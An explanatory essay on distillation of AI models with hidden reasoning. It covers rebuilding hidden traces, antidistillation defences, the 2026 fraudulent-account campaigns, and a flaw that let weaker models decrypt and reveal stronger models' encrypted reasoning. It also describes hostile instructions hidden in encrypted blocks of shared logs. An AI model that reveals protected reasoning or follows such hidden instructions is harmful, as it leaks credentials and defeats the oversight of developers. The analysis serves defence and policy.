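Suppose the question is 47 × 36. If the teacher's text is just "1,692", the student has to learn to produce the answer in one step, and it may memorise the number. A trace that shows 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 and then adds them gives the student three easier steps, which also work for other numbers. Once the student has learned to write such steps, it can use earlier results to work out later ones.

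This helps to explain why Gudibande and colleagues reported in 2023 that student models picked up a chatbot's style but little of its ability. According to *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of notes on distillation, the gap between student and teacher barely closed on unfamiliar tasks. Those students learned from ordinary chat answers, not from thousands of worked solutions.

### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

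Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could replace hidden reasoning traces with invented ones. The attacker takes traces from a surrogate model, whose reasoning they can read, and shortens them into summaries like those that commercial APIs return. They then train a second model, the inversion model, to write a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary. Given the answers and summaries from a model that hides its reasoning, the inversion model can write traces for training a student model.

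The invented trace doesn't have to match the hidden reasoning, as long as it is a good worked solution. The inversion model can be much weaker than its target, because explaining a correct answer is easier than finding it.

The researchers first used R1 as the target so they could compare the invented traces with real ones. Their surrogate had only 1.5 billion parameters. The invented traces were on average 81 per cent as long as R1's and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. Traces written by an ordinary model without special training were only 16 per cent as long and scored 35.

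They then attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The students were two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly on MATH500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam).

| What the student learned from | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
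|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1 as the surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
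| The same, without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |

Training directly on the answers and summaries made both student models much worse, while training on traces rebuilt from the same material usually improved them. On MATH500, Qwen scored 19.8 per cent after the first kind of training and 76.0 per cent after the second. But it had scored 71.2 per cent before any extra training, apparently because its developers had optimised it for that test, so the rebuilt traces added only 4.8 points. JEEBench is more informative, and Qwen's score there rose from 28.3 to 43.7 per cent.

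R1's own traces produced the same 43.7 per cent without any queries to OpenAI, and Llama learned more from them than from the rebuilt traces. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on both tests, so an attacker who already had R1 gained little from the hidden model.

The weak surrogate better tests the case where the hidden model is far ahead of any model whose reasoning the attacker can read. In the attack on GPT-5.4 mini, it gave Qwen modest gains and Llama almost none on JEEBench. It worked better against R1, where Qwen reached 36.3 per cent on JEEBench and Llama 24.2 per cent, compared with 43.7 and 23.8 per cent using R1's real traces.

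None of the rebuilt traces from GPT-5.4 mini improved either student model's programming. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, Qwen scored no higher than its original 28.9 per cent, and Llama fell from 13.1 to about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the traces' mathematical style didn't suit the task.

The attack is cheap. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. More data made the attack more effective. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0 per cent with 5,000 queries to 80.8 per cent with 15,000.

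Withholding the summaries too would protect some models more than others. When R1 was the surrogate, removing the summaries lowered Qwen's JEEBench score by only two points. When the weak surrogate was used and R1 was the target, removing them lowered Qwen's score from 36.3 to 29.7 per cent and Llama's from 24.2 to 16.3, close to where they started. A provider whose model is well ahead of the open ones therefore has more reason to withhold summaries, although its customers would then have no account of the reasoning.

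### Practice after distillation

A company that wants the best possible model would keep training after distillation, probably with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at each problem. Javaheri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made defences look too strong because they tested the student before this step.

Reinforcement learning can improve a method only if the model sometimes succeeds with it. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8 per cent chance of solving the problem in eight tries, so training rarely has anything to reward. If training on imperfect traces raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance rises to 57 per cent, so the traces only need to be good enough to produce some successes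 that reinforcement learning can build on.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with an open teacher model whose full traces they could see. They summarised the traces and had a small, weak model with no special training expand the summaries into full solutions. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on either the real traces or the expanded ones, followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems it solved.

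| What the student learned from | Two harder tests, after distillation | Two harder tests, after reinforcement learning | Easier test, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | – | 16.1 | 40.7 |
| Full traces | 13.1 | 21.5 | 48.7 |
| Expanded summaries | 10.4 | 21.8 | 36.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries was clearly behind the one trained on full traces on the harder tests. Afterwards, it had caught up, and both did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. On the easier test, a set of school word problems, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one given no traces. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning fixed that, but the student trained on full traces then scored slightly higher on the harder tests, at 24.3 per cent compared with 22.1.

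The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they could compare the results with full traces, which they obtained through a flaw in how the companies handled encrypted reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries again did about as well on hard problems as those trained on full traces. Traces that the weak model wrote without the summaries didn't help, so the useful information must have come from the commercial models.

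These experiments used students with at most 3 billion parameters and covered only mathematics. The choice of student also matters, because Qwen2.5 models reached the same scores after reinforcement learning whether they had learned from full traces, expanded summaries or nothing. Tests on those models therefore can't determine whether hiding traces works.

### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

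In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued that protecting exact traces matters for cybersecurity. In the experiment behind this argument, which O'Shei describes, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first on the teacher's text and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries.

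OpenAI's experiment and the one by Javaheri and colleagues made different comparisons, which is why their results seem to conflict. By O'Shei's account, OpenAI's students learned from the summaries themselves, while Javaheri's learned from full solutions that another model had written from the summaries. That step can make a large difference. Qwen scored 19.8 per cent on MATH500 after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, but 73.2 per cent or more after training on traces rebuilt from them. OpenAI's result shows that exact traces are more useful than bare summaries, but an attacker would do better to expand the summaries before training on them.

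The tasks also differed. In Javaheri's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, so a summary could keep most of what mattered. An agent looking for a security flaw in a large program may write tens of thousands of tokens, including ideas it tried and dropped. A summary has to leave out most of this, and a weak model can't easily reconstruct it.

Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to work on agents as well, because agents return many intermediate outputs that an attacker can use. They have not tested this, and there is reason for doubt because rebuilt traces did not improve programming in Zhang's study. Settling the question would require comparing exact and rebuilt traces on long coding tasks. For now, the evidence suggests that hiding traces gives little protection to short mathematical reasoning and probably more to long technical work.

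### Reasoning that teaches less

Some researchers have looked for ways to show customers a model's reasoning without letting a rival learn from it. The best-known method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how the model chooses tokens so that the reasoning trace still leads to a good answer but degrades a student model trained on it.

The provider can't know which student a copier will use, so it tests tokens on a stand-in called a proxy. It makes a second version of the proxy by nudging its parameters slightly in the direction that most increases its errors on, for example, mathematics problems. If the worse version finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, learning to write that token probably pushes a student in the same harmful direction. The harm score for each possible token is

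Δ = [log *p*(token; worse proxy) − log *p*(token; original proxy)] / *ε*

where *ε* is the size of the nudge. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(token; teacher) / *τ* + *λ*Δ)

Here *τ* sets how random the output is, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 50 per cent for "so", 40 per cent for "hence" and 10 per cent for all other words. If *λ*Δ is −0.5 for "so", 0.5 for "hence" and zero for the others, the probability of "so" falls to 29 per cent and that of "hence" rises to 62 per cent. Both words make sense in the sentence, but the one that harms a student is now more likely to appear in the trace.

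In one comparison, the teacher could still get 70 per cent of its answers right while students trained on its traces did worse than if they had never seen them. Making the teacher's output more random harmed students as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, who helped develop the method, described a setting at which the teacher was 80 per cent accurate and student accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 per cent. The traces looked mostly reasonable, but bits of computer code turned up in problems about schoolchildren's money. He expected that attackers could write filters to get round the defence.

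A provider can also alter a trace after the model has written it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of rewriting. One makes traces less useful for training, and the other adds a watermark that could help the provider prove that a rival trained on its output. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a watermark would survive if the rival trained on rebuilt traces instead.

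### Attackers who adapt

Javaheri and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to student models trained on traces altered by antidistillation sampling. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests. The mild setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10 per cent, and the stronger setting reduced it by 30 per cent.

| What the student learned from | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before and after reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after reinforcement learning |
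|---|---|---|
| No traces | 24.3 → 40.3 | 12.1 → 24.3 |
| Normal traces | 38.0 → 40.6 | 18.5 → 27.9 |
| Mildly altered traces | 34.9 → 40.8 | 17.1 → 22.3 |
| More strongly altered traces | 30.7 → 41.3 | 14.0 → 21.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students that had learned from altered traces caught up completely, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can break the defence. But normal traces had given Qwen an advantage of only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so the defence had almost no advantage to remove. The defence worked on Llama, where normal traces did help, and students that had learned from altered traces finished below the one that had seen no traces.

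The paper's title is therefore too strong a claim about this defence, but the paper's objection to the loss of accuracy is sound. Even the mild setting made the teacher wrong noticeably more often, which few providers would accept. Javaheri and colleagues also point out that Llama may have done worse simply because it learned from a worse teacher.

A copier can also adapt by giving more weight to the most valuable examples when training the student model. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) tested this against leading defences and found that the student recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than ordinary tests suggest. The method also reduced the advantage of compute-heavy defences over one the researchers had designed that needs much less compute. They conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

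*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style and structure of a trace. Even after a paraphrasing model had reworded the traces and reordered their sentences, student models trained on them still did worse. This is good evidence that the defence works against a copier who only rewords the text. But a copier could instead discard the altered reasoning and rebuild a trace from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, and no change to the visible reasoning prevents this if the answer is correct.

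Altered traces are also worse for their intended readers. Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling often makes traces ungrammatical. Another method, DOGe, produced phrases such as "savings account vertical straight line", which would confuse anyone trying to follow a calculation. Someone copying the model can also see from such oddities that a defence is in place.

Hartman and colleagues propose changing only a few important sentences in a reasoning trace. They prove that, for a simple kind of random change, the upper limit on how far a trace departs from the model's normal output is proportional to the number of tokens changed, so changing 20 tokens instead of 2,000 lowers the limit a hundredfold. Their method, TraceGuard, looks for sentences in which the model plans its next step or doubts its earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and disrupts them. Students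 trained on the disrupted traces performed worse, but the traces remained readable.

Customers checking an agent's work most need to see the sentences where it expresses doubt. If a provider alters or removes those sentences and the trace still reads fluently, a customer may trust an agent they should have stopped. A customer who knows the reasoning is hidden can look for other evidence, such as a log of what the agent did. If a provider can't show the real trace, an honest summary is therefore safer for customers than secretly edited reasoning.

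## Encrypted reasoning and the distillation campaigns of 2026

Providers that hide a model's reasoning often send it to customers in encrypted blocks. In August 2026, researchers showed that they could get OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own models to reveal the contents of these blocks. OpenAI later reported that thousands of users had exploited this weakness in July. By then, American AI companies had already accused Chinese rivals of using fake accounts to collect millions of their models' ordinary answers.

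### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political topics that would satisfy Chinese censors |
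| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it shows how useful even a very short answer can be. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the student model's attempts, and DeepSeek had Claude do the scoring. A grade of 7 out of 10 is only a few characters long, but thousands of grades can teach a model which of its own answers to repeat. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to finished answers. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

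Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

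Google also reported an attempt to copy its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests. The article also says OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models. In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation. It described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

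### Finding accounts that belong together

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Looking at single requests doesn't help much either, since a copier can ask the same things customers do. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its conclusions fully. Many companies might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

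Providers therefore look for links between accounts. Suppose 500 accounts each send 200 questions about tax law. Each account looks like it belongs to a small accountancy firm, but together they have sent 100,000 questions on one narrow subject. If they also share a dozen payment cards and are active at the same times of day, one organisation probably controls them. Anthropic's evidence against DeepSeek included shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account.

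Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical details attached to requests to identify the companies. It says these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic has therefore offered some evidence for its accusation, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

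Banning accounts has a limited effect if they are easy to replace. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. It also shares signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a network banned by one company can't simply move to another.

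### Why the customer holds the encrypted reasoning

A provider could keep every reasoning trace only on its own servers. But a trace of 2,500 tokens takes roughly 10 kilobytes, so a service with a billion requests a day would have to store another 10 terabytes daily and find the right trace quickly whenever a customer continued a task. Sending the trace to the customer avoids both the storage and the lookup.

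*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes how encrypted reasoning works. The server encrypts the reasoning with a secret key and adds an authentication tag, a short code calculated from the key and the encrypted text. The customer can't read the resulting block without the key. If the customer changes even one character, the tag no longer matches and the server can reject the block.

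The tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't prove that the block belongs to the conversation in which it arrives, unless the provider includes more information when calculating the tag. The cryptographer Green had already shown in 2026 that customers could reuse blocks outside their original context. Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks also worked across users and across many models from the same company, and concluded that each provider seemed to use one key for all its blocks.

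This flexibility was useful to honest customers, which may be why providers allowed it:

| What a customer could change | Honest use | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Shorten or correct its earlier messages | Someone can put the reasoning in a context that helps to expose it |
| The account | Continue a task after switching accounts | A stranger can use a block from someone else's log |
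| The model | Move a task to a cheaper model | Someone can use a model with weaker safeguards |

The researchers showed that someone could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and get it to write out the contents. The company's server decrypted the reasoning for the weaker model, so they did not have to break the encryption. Companies train their best models heavily to keep their reasoning private, but often give less of this training to smaller models built for speed and low cost.

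In July 2026, this worked with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though not with every combination. For example, Anthropic's other models could not read reasoning from Claude Fable 5. The researchers had no original traces to compare with their results, so they checked the length of the recovered traces against the token counts that the APIs report for billing. On 120 programming problems, the recovered traces were usually about as long as the hidden ones. This makes it unlikely that the weaker model invented or summarised the reasoning, though it doesn't prove that every word is right.

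### Passwords in shared logs

Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI agents to report a bug or show others how they solved a problem. Many of these logs contain encrypted reasoning blocks, which look like long strings of random characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories and decoded them. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information.

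That is about one item for every 570 blocks, though some blocks may have contained several. Not all of the logs recorded people's ordinary work, but genuine user sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal e-mail addresses. A single API key can let a stranger run up charges on someone's account or read a company's files.

Some of these programmers had tried to remove private details before publishing. For example, a developer might ask an agent to repair a database, and the agent might repeat the database password in its reasoning. The developer could delete the password from every readable line without seeing that it also appears in the encrypted block. In other cases, the service had added personal information from the model's memory of earlier conversations, so someone who checked only what they had typed would not have known it was there.

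The flaw created two other dangers. A model sometimes works through harmful information in its reasoning before refusing to give it in the answer, and anyone who recovered the reasoning could read that information. An attacker could also hide instructions in an encrypted block and publish the block in a log. If a developer's agent continued from that log, it might follow instructions that the developer could not see.

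The safest course is to delete encrypted reasoning before sharing a log, since readers can't use it anyway. Anyone who has already published it should replace the passwords and keys the agent had access to, because deleting the log doesn't help if someone has copied it.

### The July campaign and the accusations of September

OpenAI saw the attack in use before Panfilov and colleagues published. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first noticed a little suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it then fully stopped the operation.

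At the July peak, each user sent only four of these prompts on average. A daily limit of 100 requests per account would not have stopped any of them, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across thousands of accounts.

OpenAI published its account on 30 September. It said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and the company told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the attack took place, since independent researchers had shown that the method worked. It is much weaker evidence about who was responsible, and it doesn't justify blaming Moonshot for all 15,000 users.

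OpenAI also said that the operators had not gained direct access to stored conversations, which distinguishes the campaign from an ordinary data breach. The reasoning they wanted came from the model's responses, and harm to other customers was limited unless the operators also had blocks from those customers' logs.

Earlier in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint warning about distillation by six Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies advised providers to monitor for distillation, share intelligence and change their responses to suspected distillers. Changing responses is riskier than blocking requests, because a wrongly suspected customer may rely on a worse answer without knowing it, while one whose request is blocked can see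 the problem and complain.

### Tying a block to its conversation

To close the loophole, a provider has to check where a block came from as well as whether it is genuine. A standard way to do this is to include the conversation and the account in the calculation of the tag:

tag = *F*(*K*, encrypted reasoning, *H*(earlier messages), account)

Here *F* is the function that calculates the tag, *K* is the provider's secret key, and *H* turns the earlier messages into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. When the customer sends the block back, the server recalculates the tag from the messages and account in the new request. If someone has moved the block to another conversation, the two tags don't match. The customer still stores the block, so the provider doesn't need a large database of traces.

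Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check of this kind. The API compares the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the earlier messages with those that produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they differ. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all accounts. On four slightly older models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. This gives established customers more time to adapt, but a distiller who controls an old account can still edit conversations on those models.

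On four models, a separate check allows only the account that created a block, or a linked account, to use the reasoning inside. This protects people who publish logs and stops distillers from using their collected blocks on new accounts after a ban. Opus 5.5 is not one of the four, so the check doesn't make it safe to publish every log. Anthropic has also restricted the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones.

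According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API instead drops the reasoning that followed an edited message and continues automatically. That is more convenient than an error, but a developer who doesn't notice may wonder why the model no longer follows its plan.

Tying blocks to conversations can't stop someone from asking for the reasoning in the conversation where it belongs. Providers also train their models to refuse such requests and use classifiers, programs that look for extraction attempts. One of OpenAI's classifiers checks the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them. Anthropic's classifiers work in two stages, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits.

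### How well the defences work

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. The company measured this itself. The range is wide. A distiller who once obtained a billion tokens would still get 100 million after a 90 per cent reduction, but only 10 million after 99 per cent.

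Anthropic's summary of the post says that the company reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 per cent. But a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of *reasoning* tokens extracted was 10 to 100 times lower. A count of reasoning tokens would miss distillation that uses only Claude's ordinary answers, as well as any reasoning that distillers obtained without Anthropic noticing.

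A copier does worse without the full reasoning, although how much worse depends on the task and on how the copier uses the summaries. In Anthropic's own experiment, according to 许, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a programming test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries. The measures therefore protect something valuable, but reducing extracted reasoning by 90 per cent or more doesn't make copies 90 per cent worse.

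OpenAI published test results in November. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short machine-written news item, gives two success rates from tests with six AI models acting as attackers. O'Shei reports the same figures for the first, which compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each rate is the chance that one attempt succeeds, we can work out how many attempts an attacker would need to collect 10,000 traces:

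| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts needed before | Attempts needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 18,500 | 5 million |
| From the current request | 22.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 43,700 | 1.1 million |

The fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent makes the first kind of attack 270 times harder. But an attacker can choose the easier kind, so the number of attempts needed for 10,000 traces rises 60-fold, from about 18,500 to 1.1 million. This is still a large improvement, especially if the extra attempts help OpenAI find the accounts involved.

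The figures are averages from OpenAI's own tests, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) notes. An average can hide a successful method. If five of the six attacking models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.2 per cent, and a real attacker would copy the sixth model's method. People with months to study the new defences may also find methods that OpenAI didn't test. A fair test would let outside researchers adapt their attacks to the finished system and report the highest success rate as well as the average.

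GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign. Attacks on it succeeded 54 per cent of the time, which suggests that banning the people behind one campaign did little to make the next model resistant.

Both companies also report many bans, but the counts are harder to interpret. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, according to 许. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week, and 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that it removes whole networks of connected accounts at once. A rising number of bans could mean that detection has improved, that there are more distillers, or that the same distillers keep opening new accounts.

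### The cost to honest developers

Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages. A coding agent that works for several hours may fill the space available for its conversation, so the developer's program might replace the first 50 messages with a short summary. Under Anthropic's new rule, the API then returns an error because the reasoning after the summary was generated from the original messages. Programs that add reminders or change the agent's tools partway through a task can trigger the same error.

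Developers can tell the API to remove the affected reasoning and continue, but the model may then have to redo some of that reasoning. If the API drops 20 blocks of 2,000 tokens each, the model loses 40,000 tokens of reasoning, and the customer pays for whatever the model repeats. Anthropic warns that removing reasoning can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a temporary measure.

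Anthropic offers its own beta features for summarising old messages and changing an agent's tools without breaking the check. Keeping earlier messages unchanged also lets the service reuse more cached work, which lowers costs and speeds up replies, so some developers may end up with a better program. But developers whose programs work with several providers face more work, and those who adopt Anthropic's features will find it harder to switch to a competitor.

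Classifiers also sometimes block honest requests. According to 许, Anthropic's classifiers do this less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Someone who asks ten questions a day would, on average, have less than one wrongly blocked every three months. But an agent may send 500 requests in a single task. If the rate were 0.1 per cent and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one during the task would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

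Even when a classifier has a low error rate, most of the requests it blocks can be legitimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches every attempt but also blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it would correctly block one and wrongly block about ten. The real proportion of extraction attempts may be quite different, but this is a good reason not to ban a customer after a single alarm.

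Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Repeated attempts now cost distillers money. But as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out, honest customers may also have to pay for requests that get no response from the model. Anthropic could refund customers whose earlier requests triggered no alarms. This would cost it little and still keep repeated attempts expensive.

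According to 许, Anthropic told customers and competitors that its defences had also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. Distillers pay for access, so a provider that serves them earns more in the short term. If only one provider turns them away, they can switch to another with weaker defences.

### The dispute over distillation

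Anthropic and OpenAI present distillation as a danger to the public as well as to their businesses. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading American models, and that developers have released distilled models without equally strong safeguards. If such a model is free to download, nobody can withdraw it, even after someone uses it to attack a hospital's computers.

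The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats distillation as a national security issue. CNAS (2026) defines adversarial distillation as the large-scale extraction of American models' capabilities, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or companies under its control. This definition suits a debate about competition with China better than one about safety, because it would not cover an American start-up that opened thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude, although the start-up's model might be just as dangerous.

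Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress doesn't prove US limits on selling them advanced chips useless, because much of that progress comes from distilling American models. Large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, so in its view the limits also slow distillation. This argument may be right, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can credit the limits if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. A fair test would require an estimate of how much distillation contributes.

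The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a developer gained. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train large models. But student models have improved after training on only 10,000 well-chosen examples, and MiniMax had 13 million exchanges. A developer that already has a strong model may gain a lot in one skill, such as using software tools, even if most of its model's ability didn't come from Claude.

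Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusations, points out that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data (text that a model wrote). This is a common step in building models, so finding that a company used it doesn't show how much of its success came from elsewhere.

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. In one example, they gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the opening of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning about a physics problem. Kimi's final answer then began with the same heading as Claude's and an almost identical explanation. The resemblance is consistent with distillation, but the researchers had supplied the opening of the reasoning, and both models used a standard method for the problem. Kimi could also have learned Claude's style from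 text that Claude's users posted online.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' accusations on 9 September, saying that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. The ministry is right about the technique. CNAS itself notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open Olmo 3 model, and that OpenAI sells tools for customers who want to distil its models. But that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because a company can use a legitimate technique on data it obtained by deception.

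Calling the campaigns "theft" makes the legal position sound clearer than it is. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the three American companies considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service, which are a contract. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, explains that ordinary answers are hard to treat as trade secrets because a company must make reasonable efforts to keep a trade secret hidden, and anyone with an account can get the answers.

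LawAI adds that a case about full hidden reasoning would be different. OpenAI therefore has a stronger argument about the July campaign than it would have about a rival collecting ordinary answers. A court might still ask whether encryption was a reasonable effort if someone could get at the contents through another customer's account. Tying blocks to conversations and accounts could help providers in court as well as make their services more secure.

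Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. The Decoder opens its report on Google's and OpenAI's complaints of data theft with "yes, you read that right". Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. A novelist whose book a chatbot can recite may have little sympathy for the chatbot's maker when it objects to a rival training on its output.

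This criticism weakens the companies' claim that it is unfair to learn from their work without permission. It doesn't excuse fake accounts. It also doesn't weaken the safety argument, because a model that helps people attack hospitals is dangerous regardless of how the model it was distilled from got its training data. But governments that want to protect AI companies from unauthorised copying should be able to explain why authors deserve less protection.

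The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agrees that the threat is serious but urges policymakers to avoid harming the wider AI industry. A law against training on another model's output could catch a university that builds a small medical model with the provider's permission, or a researcher who studies a few thousand answers. A law against using false identities to collect data on a large scale would be better targeted, because it would cover the conduct Anthropic described in February without making an ordinary training method illegal.

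## How to decide what to return

Laws against fake accounts could take years to pass, but a provider can change what its API returns at any time. The table compares the fields attackers have used so far and the attempts to protect them.

| Field | Who needs it | What it leaked | Remedy | Cost of the remedy | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Lenders, fraud teams and others who rank cases | Whole models, sometimes for a few cents | Round the scores or return only labels | Less precise ranking, or none | A close copy, for 20 to 100 times as many queries |
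| Log-probabilities, with logit bias | Developers who check how sure a model is, and auditors | A model's width, its final layer and hidden prompts | Restrict the combination, or drop log-probabilities | Harder to check calibration or notice a changed model | A rough estimate of the width, at great expense |
| Answer text | Everyone | Memorised books and personal details, and the model's skills | Train the model not to recite, and filter its output | Some blocked answers | Some memorised text, and the skills |
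| Embeddings | Companies that search their documents | The original text, including patients' names | Add noise, and guard vectors like the text itself | Worse search if the noise is strong | The subject, and often much of the wording |
| Packet sizes and timing | Nobody, though readers like streaming | Topics of conversations, and other customers' prompts | Padding, grouped tokens and separate caches | A little data, delay and repeated work | Some topics, and the answer's length |
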